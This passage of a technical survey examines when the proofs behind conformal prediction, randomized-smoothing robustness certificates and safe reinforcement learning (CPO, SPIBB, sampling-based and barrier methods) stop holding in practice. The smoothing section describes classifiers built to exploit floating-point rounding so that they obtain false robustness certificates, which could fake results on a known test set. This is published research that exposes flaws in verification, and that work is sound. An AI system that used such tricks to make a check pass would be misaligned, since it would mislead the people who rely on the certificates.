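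How much of the coverage guarantee the physician loses depends on what she decided beforehand. Conformal sets from the same scores are nested, so the 98% set always lies inside the 99% set. If she decided never to go below 98%, every set she uses contains the 98% set, so her overall coverage is at least 98%.

The levels she reports can still understate how often the sets miss the right diagnosis. Suppose she switches from an alpha of 1% to 2% for the hardest 10% of her patients. The alphas she reports then average 1.1%, but the sets could miss the right diagnosis for 2% of all patients. These misses could all be among the hard cases, where the miss rate would then be 20% instead of the 2% she reports.

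If no limit on alpha is set in advance, the theorem guarantees no level of coverage. A user could always raise alpha until the prediction set contains only the label with the lowest score. Coverage would then equal how often that label is correct, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that.

To measure how far the reported levels can be from the true ones, we can count each miss as 1 divided by the alpha reported for it, and each success as 0. A miss at a reported 2% then counts as 50. If alpha is fixed in advance, the average count is at most 1. If alpha is chosen afterwards, the worst case is an alpha that is always just large enough to exclude the true label. With n calibration examples, the average is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/(n + 1), which is 5.2 when n is 100. Gauthier and colleagues build their sets from a different statistic, the e-value, which keeps the average at or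 below 1 however the user picks alpha. This bound does not guarantee coverage at any particular level.

### Retrying calibration splits

Users normally split their labeled data at random into training and calibration sets, and a new random seed gives a new split. Even if they use the first split they draw, coverage depends on which examples are in the calibration set.

For independent examples without ties, this coverage exactly follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k (*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, 2026). With 100 examples and an alpha of 0.1, k is 91. The mean coverage is then 90.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, and 5.5% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%.

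By the same formula, 19.7% of calibration sets of ten examples give coverage below 85%, whatever the model and the data. This is close to the 19% that Kladny and colleagues measured.

Users see even more variation than this because they observe a limited number of cases. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) derives the exact distribution of coverage in a finite batch, which depends only on alpha, the number of calibration examples and the batch size. For 100 calibration examples and 100 new patients, the standard deviation is 4.2 points. Users can calculate this before collecting any data.

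The relevant number of examples may be much smaller than the whole dataset. In aircraft design, for example, engineers want a separate error estimate for each region of the aircraft and may have little data for some regions (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*).

Choosing a calibration set after seeing its results voids the guarantee, though this spread alone does not. Suppose someone keeps the same trained model, draws 20 calibration sets of 100 examples, and reports the one with the smallest prediction sets. For a fixed score function, smaller prediction sets come from a lower threshold, which also lowers coverage, so the user has picked the calibration set with the lowest coverage of the 20. If the calibration sets are independent, this coverage is typically about 84%, and there is a 68% chance that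 it is below 85%. The guarantee would still hold if the user had picked one of the 20 at random.

Yang and Kuchibhotla observe that their proof also covers a user who picks among several splits, even if the user trains a new model for each one. The number of splits then replaces K. For 20 splits with 100 calibration examples each, the proof guarantees coverage of at least 74%. This is below the typical 84% because the bound holds for any dependence between the splits and any way of choosing among them.

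### The step size in adaptive conformal inference

Exchangeability is implausible for many kinds of data that arrive in order. A stock's daily price swings during a financial crisis, for example, look nothing like those of the calm years before it. Gibbs and Candès developed adaptive conformal inference for such data. It replaces the fixed alpha with a working level that changes after every outcome:

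next level = current level + γ (α − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if the last set omitted the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used an alpha of 0.1 and a γ of 0.005. With these values, each miss lowers the working level by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.0005.

The proof makes no assumption about the data, but it does need the method to behave in a certain way at the extremes. When the working level is below 0, the set must contain every possible value, so a miss is impossible and the level rises. When the level is above 1, the set must be empty, so a miss is certain and the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates over T steps shows that the number of misses beyond the expected αT equals the total drop in the level divided by γ. Since the drop is limited, so is the number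 of extra misses. If the starting level is α₁, the miss rate differs from alpha by at most

( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With a starting level of 0.1, a γ of 0.005 and 500 steps, the bound is 0.905/2.5, or 0.362. Any miss rate from 0 to 46% therefore satisfies the bound. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take 18,100 steps, or about 72 years of trading days.

The formula limits too many misses, the error that matters for safety, more loosely than it needs to. Most of the 0.362 allows for too few misses. Too many misses can lower the level only from 0.1 to −0.005, which allows at most 21 more misses than expected. The same proof therefore limits the miss rate over the first 500 steps to 14.2%.

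This tighter limit applies only from the start of a run. Gibbs and Candès judged their method by its coverage in moving windows of 500 trading days, and the working level could have any value when a window begins. In the worst case it is near 1, and a sudden change in the data could then cause more than 200 misses in a row before the level reached 0. The proof allows a miss rate of about 50% in such a window. This case is extreme because the level would need about seven years without a miss to climb from 0.1 to near 1. In their stock market tests, coverage in these windows stayed close to 90%, which the theorem does not explain.

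The bound holds for every positive step size γ and every sequence of data, though γ affects how strong it is. A user may therefore compare several values of γ on past data and report the best, whereas choosing a score function this way would void the standard guarantee. But if γ changes in the middle of a run, the sum no longer simplifies, and the count of steps in effect starts again.

A larger γ gives a better bound but not necessarily better predictions. With a γ of 1, the bound over 500 steps is only 0.004. But after a miss at a level of 0.1, the level drops to −0.8 and the next eight sets contain every possible value. The method gets its 90% coverage largely by alternating between these useless sets and risky ones.

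Some of this instability is unavoidable. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, studied methods that must keep the long-run miss rate close to alpha on every possible sequence. If the permitted gap between the miss rate and alpha shrinks faster than 1/√T, as it does in adaptive conformal inference with a constant step size, any such method must lose some accuracy at individual steps when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

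The long-run bound does not limit the chance of a miss at any single step, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) points out. Gibbs and Candès also proved a bound on coverage at individual times, but it needs much stronger assumptions, including that the prediction model stays fixed as data arrive. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) says none of that bound's main assumptions is reasonable in practice.

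A small change to how the method handles extreme levels can void the long-run guarantee. *SPLICE* (2026), which describes a method for filling gaps in time series, restates the theorem for a version that clamps the working level between a small number ε and 1 − ε, and derives a bound of 0.046 for 2,184 hourly steps. But the proof adds up the updates, and clamping cancels part of any update that would push the level past a limit, so the sum no longer equals the change in the level. Clamping also keeps the level from going below 0, where the method would have to return every possible value. If the set at level ε is finite, the true value could fall outside it at every step after the level reaches ε. The level would then stay at ε, and the miss rate would approach 100%.

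## What the proofs require in certified robustness

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, so its theorem sets conditions only on the noise and the votes. Every altered version of an image must get noise of the same strength as the original, the votes must come from the classifier itself, and the computer must add the noise exactly, which ordinary computers don't do.

### The certified radius

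Suppose sigma is 0.5 and the underlying classifier labels 99.9% of all possible noisy copies of an image "stop sign". An attacker then changes the image. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate how large the change can be before the label given to most noisy copies could change. To do this, they find the most vulnerable classifier among all those that would label 99.9% of the original image's noisy copies "stop sign".

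1. The attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The cloud keeps its shape because sigma stays the same.
2. The worst classifier mislabels only 0.1% of the original cloud. This does the most damage if the mislabeled images are common in the shifted cloud but rare in the original one. Such images lie farthest out in the direction of the attack.
3. The worst classifier's boundary is therefore flat and at right angles to the attack. In a normal distribution, 0.1% of values lie more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean, so the boundary is 3.09 × 0.5, or about 1.55, from the original image.
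4. If the attack is shorter than 1.55, the center of the shifted cloud is still on the correct side of the boundary, and so are more than half of the copies. The label stays "stop sign".

For a top label with probability p, the same steps give

certified radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. In the example, an attack of size 1 could cut the vote for "stop sign" from 99.9% to 86%, and an attack of size 2 could cut it to 18%.

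Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula gives the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the vote and sigma alone. For any attack longer than that radius, there is a classifier that is consistent with the same vote on the original image but changes its label under the attack. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires a more lopsided vote, a higher sigma, or some knowledge about the classifier beyond its votes.

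### Sampling and the certification error level

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label, then 100,000 fresh copies to find a lower confidence limit for its probability. If the network labels 99,900 of these copies "stop sign", the limit is 0.99865 and the radius is 1.50, instead of the 1.55 given by the observed fraction of 0.999.

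This small reduction is essential because the raw share of votes is higher than the true probability about half the time, and the formula then gives a radius that the true probability does not support. If the vote is unanimous, the raw share is 1 and the formula gives an infinite radius. Súkeník and colleagues suspect that one published method used raw shares, though its description left some doubt.

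At a certification error level of 0.001, a user who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to 10 false certificates. The real number may be lower, because a confidence limit that is too high produces a false certificate only if the classifier is close to the worst case. The user has no way to identify and remove the false ones.

If the user wants a 99.9% probability that all 10,000 certificates are true, the level for each image has to be 0.001 divided by 10,000. With a sigma of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, this lowers the largest radius the procedure can give only slightly, from 1.91 to 1.80.

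The user can choose any number of copies, as long as they fix it in advance. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100,000 lowers the largest possible radius from 1.91 to 1.60, but the certificates are just as reliable. The usual confidence limit is not valid if the user keeps adding copies until the radius looks large enough, because each extra check is another chance to get a favorable vote by luck.

Trying several noise levels causes a similar problem. Suppose a user certifies an image at ten values of sigma and keeps the largest radius. Each run has at most a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate for its own smoothed classifier, but the largest radius may well come from a run whose random sample overstated the vote. The proof then guarantees only that the chance of a false certificate is at most 1%, which allows an expected 100 false certificates in 10,000 images. Keeping the best of K noise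 levels multiplies the bound by K. The user can restore the original bound by dividing the allowed failure probability by K for each run, or by choosing sigma first and then certifying with fresh noisy copies.

A less obvious version of this mistake concerns the number of classes. The formula above treats all the other labels as one class, so the top label needs more than half of the votes. Cohen and colleagues' full theorem also uses the runner-up's probability, and can certify an image whose top two labels get 40% and 20%. But any class could be the true runner-up, so the user needs a confidence limit for every class. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) say in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* that earlier papers divided the error level by two when they should have divided it by the number of classes, which is 1,000 for ImageNet. Their method groups unlikely classes,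 so it needs fewer limits and a smaller correction.

### Replacing the votes

Certification is slow because the classifier has to label every noisy copy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this work by running the network once. It approximates the network near the image with a linear function, derives an approximate distribution for the network's outputs under noise, and draws 100,000 votes from that distribution. It then puts the resulting confidence limit into Cohen and colleagues' formula.

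The confidence limit accounts for the randomness of these draws, but not for the difference between the approximation and the network. Lin and colleagues say that their method preserves the formal guarantee, and they prove a bound on one of the approximation errors. But the bound contains a constant with no stated value, applies when the outputs vary little under noise, and assumes the linear approximation. The radius does not account for any of these errors, so the smoothing theorem does not support it.

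Their results give some reason to worry about the gap. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, they tested networks that had been trained without noise, using a sigma of 0.5 for the smoothing. Ordinary smoothing certified correct labels for only 8.4% of the images at radius 0 and for none at radius 1. The new method certified 75.2% at radius 1. Ordinary smoothing did badly because networks trained without noise often mislabel the noisy copies, and the theorem relies on the votes from those copies.

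### Why sigma must not depend on the image

Some methods change sigma from image to image. In 2020, for example, Alfarra and colleagues proposed adjusting it for each test image to maximize the certified radius.

A smoothed classifier that chooses sigma for each image also chooses a new sigma for the attacked image. The certificate describes only how the classifier with the original sigma would label the attacked image, so it doesn't cover the label that the classifier with the new sigma gives.

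Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample with two-dimensional inputs. The underlying classifier returns "inside" for points within distance 1 of the origin and "outside" for all others. At a point 50 units from the origin, the certified radius keeps growing as sigma grows. With a sigma of 20, it is about 77, so the certificate guarantees the label "outside" at the origin too. The classifier smoothed with that sigma does return "outside" there, because nearly all noisy copies of the origin land outside the small circle. But if the search for sigma at the origin starts from 0.25, it moves to a smaller value and the label is "inside", so the certificate is false for the method as a whole.

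In the same example, the radius for most classifiers grows without limit as sigma grows, so no sigma maximizes it. The search's step size and number of steps are therefore hidden settings that determine sigma and the reported radius. A search that starts at the origin with too large a sigma can even end with the wrong label and a very large certified radius.

### How similar the noise levels must be

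A small difference in sigma can change which label wins the vote, because images have thousands of pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so with a sigma of 0.5, the total length of the noise is almost always close to 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. With a sigma of 0.45, it is close to 24.9. The noisy copies at the two levels therefore form separate shells around the same image. A classifier could give one label to everything within 26.3 of the image and another label to everything beyond. The vote would then be almost unanimous at either noise level, but for different labels.

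Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the certified image, σ₁ a lower one at a nearby image, N the number of input values, and u the ratio σ₁²/σ₀². If

ln(u) + 1 − u < 2 ln(1 − p) / N

then no proof based only on the votes can certify the nearby image, however close it is. A similar condition applies when σ₁ is higher than σ₀. The table shows the smallest ratio σ₁/σ₀ that escapes the first condition.

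| Dataset | Input values | Top-class probability 0.9 | Top-class probability 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.994 |

On CIFAR-10, an image with a sigma of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.999 would have a radius of 1.55 under a constant sigma. Certifying that whole radius requires every image within it to have a sigma of at least about 0.477. Meeting this minimum is not sufficient, because the limits in the table apply even at distance zero and become stricter as the attack gets larger. A search for the best sigma at each image is random and sensitive to its starting point, and Súkeník and colleagues find it hard to believe that it would keep neighboring values this close.

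They also prove that varying sigma can never give a larger radius than the constant-sigma formula gives for the same sigma and the same vote. If a method varies sigma but its reported radius comes from the standard formula, that radius is therefore only an upper bound on the radius that can be proved.

### Valid ways to vary the noise

The direct repair is to limit how fast sigma changes. Súkeník and colleagues make sigma depend on an image's average distance to its nearest neighbors in the training data, and they prove a limit on sigma's rate of change. At their slower rate, sigma can change by at most about 1% over a distance of 1. For each candidate radius, the procedure assumes the most harmful noise levels that this limit allows. Like the norm bound, the rate is a conditional setting, but the designer can prove its value because it describes a function the designer wrote.

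The gains were modest. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the method certified more images than constant noise did when sigma was about 0.12 or 0.25, but generally did worse at 0.5. Ordinary accuracy did not change significantly. Numerical problems kept the method from working on ImageNet.

Another repair keeps sigma constant within regions. A 2021 method by Wang and colleagues divides the input space into regions and confines each certificate to one region. Alfarra and colleagues later revised their own method along similar lines. The revised version stores every image it has certified, gives any later image within an earlier image's radius that image's label, and shrinks new radii so that they do not overlap old ones.

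Súkeník and colleagues accept that this removes direct contradictions, as long as the system keeps its memory. But the classifier then depends on the order in which images arrive, which an attacker might control. Two phones with the same software could also label the same image differently unless they shared their memories. A further objection is that the smoothing formula becomes unnecessary, since the memory alone enforces the certificates. They estimate that a system could give every one of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images a radius of 4 or 5 without overlap, whatever classifier it used.

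Varying the noise between pixels is much safer than varying it between images. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for noise that is stronger in some pixels than in others. The proof divides each pixel's change by that pixel's noise multiplier, which turns the problem back into ordinary smoothing. The guarantee holds if the same multipliers apply to every image, whether they follow a fixed pattern, such as less noise in the middle of the image, or a network learns them from the training data.

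The certified region is then stretched, and the radius that holds in every direction depends on the smallest multiplier. If half of the pixels have a multiplier of 0.5 and the other half 2, the guaranteed radius is half of what the formula would give for the same vote with all multipliers at 1. Hong and colleagues also report the region's overall size, using the geometric mean of the multipliers, but they describe this as an auxiliary measure and not a formal guarantee. In this example the geometric mean is 1, so the measure shows no loss.

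Their most flexible version computes new multipliers for each image, and it has the same problem as before. Hong and colleagues argue that this version is sound because the multipliers depend only on the clean image and stay the same for every altered version of it. The theorem holds for a classifier that does this, but a deployed system receives only the altered image, so it would compute different multipliers and therefore use a different smoothed classifier.

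### Exact arithmetic

A certificate can be false even with a constant sigma, because computers store a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents classifiers built to exploit this rounding.

A calculator that keeps three significant digits shows how this works. Adding noise of −0.814 to a pixel value of 0.824 gives 0.010. No noise value can turn 0.824 into 0.0104, because the noise would have to be −0.8136, which has too many digits. But adding noise of 0.0104 to a pixel value of 0 does give 0.0104. A classifier can therefore test whether a noisy value could have come from 0.824 by subtracting 0.824 and adding it back. This leaves 0.010 unchanged but turns 0.0104 into 0.010.

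Voráček and Hein's simplest classifier applies this test to a single pixel value at the computer's normal precision. It returns 1 if the value passes and 0 if not. When the true value is 210/255, or about 0.82, practically all noisy copies pass. With a sigma of 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the procedure certifies the label 1 within a radius of 1.26, even with a more cautious confidence limit than usual. A true value of 0 is well inside that radius, at a distance of 0.82, but 46% of its noisy copies pass, so its label is 0.

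The construction also works for whole images. Voráček and Hein split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and built a classifier for 1,000 test images. The standard procedure certified the correct label for all 1,000 at a radius of 3, even though the classifier mislabeled at least one point within a distance of 1 of each image. They warn that a company could add such a classifier to an ordinary network to obtain fake certificates on a known test set, while the system behaves normally on all other images.

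The theorem fails here because it relies on overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around two similar images. The clouds overlap heavily when the numbers are exact, but with rounding, a noisy pixel value from one image may have only a 99% chance of being reachable from the other. If this is true for half of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a noisy copy of one image could also be a noisy copy of the other is about 2 in 10 million.

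### Sound smoothing and ordinary networks

Voráček and Hein's repair rounds every noisy pixel value to a whole step on the 0–255 scale before it reaches the classifier. The procedure draws the rounded values directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to very high precision. It does this instead of adding noise and then rounding because the software that generates normal noise also makes rounding errors. The certificate then applies to the classifier together with its rounding step, and the only remaining assumption is a source of fair coin tosses. For the one-pixel classifier, the sound procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct.

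The repair adds almost no time if the user draws the noise once and reuses it for all images. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds with reused noise, 9.82 seconds with the standard procedure, and 31.7 seconds with new noise for every image. Reusing the noise doesn't change the expected number of false certificates, which is at most 10 in 10,000, but these errors are no longer independent and could occur together.

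The counterexample proves that the theorem does not hold for every classifier on a real computer, so a standard certificate for an ordinary network lacks a complete proof. But it does not show that such certificates are false, because Voráček and Hein designed their classifier to detect rounding, which normal training does not reward. When they applied both procedures to an existing network and 500 CIFAR-10 images, the share of certified images never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points, or two images. This is reassuring for the networks they tested, though they stress that finding no counterexample is not a proof. They also cite 2022 attacks by Jin and colleagues that point to false certificates in other certified networks.

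Methods without random noise have the same problem. Exact verifiers are supposed to find a harmful change within a given distance whenever one exists. Voráček and Hein cite two 2021 studies, by Jia and Rinard and by Zombori and colleagues, which showed that rounding errors can make these verifiers issue false certificates. Developers can prevent this by making the verifier account for possible rounding errors, and many already do.

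For networks that limit how sharply their output can change, Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors to stay small, because each layer hardly magnifies the previous layer's errors. The certificate still depends on how accurately the layers meet their limit. *LipNeXt* uses matrices that should preserve distances exactly, but it updates them with an approximate formula during training and corrects them only once per pass through the data. If each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.1%, the network could stretch them by 3.3%, and a certified radius that ignored this would be about 3% too large. A user can avoid this by measuring how much the final matrices stretch distances and reducing the radius to match.

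## What the proofs require in safe reinforcement learning

In safe reinforcement learning, the algorithm that researchers test often differs from the one in their theorem by more than a changed constant. They prove the theorem for one algorithm, find it too slow or too cautious to run, and test a variant that needs less computation. Checking a safety claim then requires comparing the two algorithms, including steps that the theorem does not cover.

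### The bound behind Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held et al., 2017) introduced CPO, a method for training neural network policies under a cost limit, d. CPO changes the policy in small steps. At each step, it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that have a predicted cost of at most d and lie inside a trust region. A policy is inside the trust region if its average divergence from the old policy, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, is at most s.

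The predictions rely on data from the old policy, so they cover the states that the old policy visits. The new policy may reach other states and incur costs there. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on this extra cost:

expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2s) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor, γ, gives a cost t steps ahead a weight of γᵗ. The last quantity, ε, is the largest expected cost advantage. It is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones. The square in the denominator appears because the drift into new states can build up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the costs there can add up over as many steps again.

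With a trust region of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the new policy's cost may exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε. Achiam and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the multiple to about 5,600. In some of their tasks, a simulated robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe zone, and the limit is 10. Even if the robot never enters the zone, its discounted total cost cannot exceed 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.034, but ε is about 1 if the new policy's action in a single state adds one expected step outside the zone.

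A smaller trust region tightens the bound, but only in proportion to the square root of the region's size. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.995 makes the bound four times as large if ε stays the same, and undoing this takes a trust region one sixteenth the size. A smaller trust region also tends to reduce ε, but not reliably, because it limits the average policy change across states, while ε is a maximum over states. The policy can change a lot in a rarely visited state without leaving the trust region.

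*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends this analysis to a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of unusually high values. Its bound also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1 and leaves out the error from estimating costs from sampled runs.

Achiam and colleagues describe an update that would keep every policy within the cost limit. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost whenever the new policy diverges from the old one. At high discount factors, this penalty is so steep that the policy would barely move, so they replaced it with a trust region. Even in theory, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) therefore guarantees only approximate compliance with the limit.

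### What the CPO code changes

The bound assumes that the computer solves each update exactly. This is impractical for a network with thousands of parameters, and the code differs from the proof in several places.

| Part of the update | In the theorem | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | The exact expectation | A straight-line approximation around the old policy, then a check against sampled data |
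| Cost advantages | Exact | Estimates that rely on a second neural network |
| Divergence | The exact average over the old policy's states | A quadratic approximation from samples, then a check against sampled data |
| No policy meets both conditions | Not covered | A recovery step that only tries to reduce the cost |

The theorem itself uses an average divergence, so the code departs from it here only by estimating that average. The recovery step is a bigger departure because the theorem gives no bound for it. CPO needs this step when earlier errors have produced a policy so far over the limit that the approximate problem has no solution.

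The advantage estimates depend on a setting that affects safety but does not appear in the theorem. This number, between 0 and 1, controls how far ahead the estimator follows the observed costs before it relies on the network's predictions. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues found that setting it to 1 made the estimator greatly overestimate how strongly the policy affected the cost, and that CPO then took unsafe steps. They tried 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5. The search was harmless in simulation, but on a real robot it would have included the unsafe steps.

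To allow for all these errors, they added a safety margin in most tasks. To the cost of being in an unsafe state, the code adds a learned model's estimate of the probability of entering one soon. This is sensible engineering, and costs stayed close to the limit in their simulations, but no theorem establishes how large the margin has to be.

### The count threshold in SPIBB

A hospital or farm may be unable to try out a new policy because its effects take years to appear, but it may still have records from the old policy, called the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) proposes a method for this case, called SPIBB. The safety event is that the new policy's expected return (discounted total reward) is at most a tolerance ζ below the baseline's.

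SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each state in the records. If the count is below a threshold, N, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It optimizes only among the actions with enough data. Laroche and colleagues start from an earlier result, which gives a threshold that is high enough if every action in every state reaches it:

N = 8V² / (ζ² (1 − γ)²) × ln( 2 S A 2ˢ / δ )

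Here, V is the largest possible absolute value of the return, S is the number of states (also the exponent of 2), A is the number of actions, and δ is the failure probability.

One test problem is a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the tolerance is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, then the logarithm is 25.6 and the factor in front is 320,000, so N is about 8.2 million. Collecting that many examples of each of the 100 combinations of square and move would take at least 820 million steps, or 26 years at one step per second.

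*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019), which tests a more gradual version of the method alongside the original, sets the threshold to 10 because this "seems to offer the best compromise". In the grid example, the formula turns a threshold of 10 into a tolerance of about 91. The theorem would then guarantee only that the new policy is at most 91 worse than the baseline, which is uninformative because no two policies can differ by more than 2. Any threshold below about 20,500 gives a tolerance above 2. Laroche and colleagues' own theorem for SPIBB has a larger constant and subtracts the improvement that the records predict, but that improvement is far too small to matter here.

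The threshold is therefore a conditional setting, like the confidence multiplier in safe Bayesian optimization, and tuning it for performance leaves the theorem without a useful guarantee. Laroche and colleagues describe it as a hyperparameter that should be large enough for safety and small enough for improvement. On the grid, no realistic set of records allows both if the formula determines what is large enough for safety. If N is 8.2 million and the records contain a million steps, SPIBB returns the baseline.

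One variant of the method may lower the baseline's probability for a rare action but not raise it. The safety theorem doesn't cover this variant, yet in the paper's experiments it was even safer than the proven version. This is probably because it can drop an action that looks bad in a few records, while the proven version must keep the baseline's probability for that action.

Laroche and colleagues searched for the best value of δ in a competing method, high-confidence policy improvement, and reported results for 0.9. The method accepts a new policy only if a statistical lower bound on its performance is high enough. If δ is the failure probability, as it usually is, that bound has a confidence of only 10%, so the guarantee is still valid but nearly worthless. In two other competing methods, every new policy failed the safety test, and the comparison includes those rejected policies.

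In 2022, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues found errors in the theory of the more gradual version, so its users had been relying on a flawed proof whatever settings they chose. The researchers corrected the theory and introduced a new algorithm that is provably safe when the number of states is finite.

### Thirty samples of the dynamics

More recent methods learn a model of the dynamics, the rule that links the current state and action to the next state. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process to represent what has been learned about the dynamics. The program draws M random functions from it, each a complete possible version of the dynamics. A policy may run only if its expected cost is within a slightly tightened limit under all M functions.

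The proof needs at least one guess to be close to the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that is safe under every guess is then safe under that one, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. The required number of guesses is

M ≥ ln(δ) / ln( 1 − exp( −D (B²/2 + φ) ) )

where D is the number of variables in the state and B is the norm bound, which engineers generally cannot supply. The quantity φ measures how hard it is to get close by luck: exp(−φ) is the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process stays within the permitted distance of its average everywhere.

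Even under the impossibly favorable assumption that φ is zero, for a state with three variables and a δ of 0.05, the formula gives 12 guesses when B is 1 and about 2.2 million when B is 3. For the model race car in Vignola and colleagues' hardware test, which has seven state variables, a B of 3 would require about 140 trillion guesses. They used 30 guesses in all their Gaussian process experiments, a number they took from an earlier method so that the two methods would need similar amounts of computation.

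The real requirement is far higher, because the permitted distance is tiny. It has to be less than

σ Δ / (√D T² C)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the dynamics, Δ is the margin by which the initial policy is known to be safe, T is the number of steps per episode and C is the highest cost per step. With a σ of 0.1, a Δ of 1, 100 steps, a C of 1 and three state variables, the distance must be below 0.000006. If the Gaussian process has a standard deviation of 1, a random function has less than a one in 200,000 chance of being that close even at a single point. For a B of 3, the formula then gives more than 10²² guesses.

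In this example, a user cannot follow Vignola and colleagues' suggestion to choose as many guesses as the computer can handle and then tighten the cost limit to match. Even with a B of 1, thirty guesses would require lowering the limit by at least 200,000, but the total cost of a 100-step episode cannot exceed 100.

The experiments depart from the proof in other ways. In the main experiments, the program draws a new random value at every step instead of following one function through the episode. No single guess can therefore be close to the truth, and Vignola and colleagues say that this procedure is "not covered by our theory". They also tested the sampling procedure from the proof, again with 30 guesses, and got similar results. The planner subtracts a fixed penalty for exceeding the cost limit, so a large enough reward can outweigh a violation. For the race car, five neural networks replace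 the Gaussian process, and the paper states that the theorems do not apply to this version.

Vignola and colleagues used experiments to tune the minimum amount of information that the program must gather in each episode. This tuning does not void their safety guarantee, because the theorem holds for any positive minimum. The value still affects how fast the program learns and how good its final policy is.

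### A barrier computed from data

*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) bounds the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The method learns a barrier function, which gives each state a nonnegative number. If that number is at most η at the start, is at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average, then by a 1967 theorem of Kushner, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. For example, if η = 0.05, ν = 1, c = 0.0005 and T = 200, the probability is at most 15%.

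Finding c is the difficult part because the dynamics are unknown. The method estimates the average rise from recorded transitions and adds an error margin proportional to both the barrier's norm and the estimate's error radius. Several details in the paper do not match the theorem's requirements.

- The theorem needs a c that is large enough for every state. The printed formula takes the smallest value over all states, which could be a misprint.
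- The paper states a failure probability of 0.00001 for the error radius, but the number in its formula matches a base-10 logarithm where the theorem has a natural one. The actual failure probability is about 0.007. With 2,000 transitions, the radius is 0.093 instead of 0.130.
- The program built the barrier itself, so it could compute the norm exactly. The paper's formula instead gives the norm of a smoothed copy under a different kernel, which need not be an upper limit.
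- The error formula has the form of a standard result for independent draws from one distribution. The recorded transitions start from different states and actions, and they come from a policy that changed as it learned.

During training, the program corrects an action only once the system is in an unsafe state. It then fits a linear model to the latest 500 transitions and looks for the closest action that the model predicts will lead back to safety. Sometimes no such action exists. Majumdar and colleagues attribute the violations during training, which exceeded 100,000 in one task, to these infeasible steps. They argue that the policies will "gradually" satisfy the constraints because the collected data do. But the collected data include infeasible steps, which do not satisfy the constraints. Their theorem also gives no rate at which violations should decline.

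They call the bounded norm a standard regularity condition and acknowledge that it does not mean the kernel can capture every safety boundary. If the kernel is too simple, they write, the guarantee applies to the best approximation of the dynamics and barrier that the kernel allows. But a robot follows its real dynamics, and the theorem does not limit how far these are from the best approximation.

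### Tuning two targets

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave much less for the theorem to cover. They first train a policy only on recorded data, so training causes no accidents. The policy takes a target reward and a target cost as inputs, but its actual cost may differ from the target. An algorithm much like SafeOpt then adjusts both targets on the real system.

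The safety theorem uses a Lipschitz constant, L, to bound how fast the actual cost can change with the targets. The experiments set L to zero. The rule as printed would then accept every pair of targets as soon as the confidence band for one safe pair had an acceptable upper edge. The code presumably checks the upper edge for each pair instead, as the SafeOpt variants without L do, and that check is sound if the confidence band is valid.

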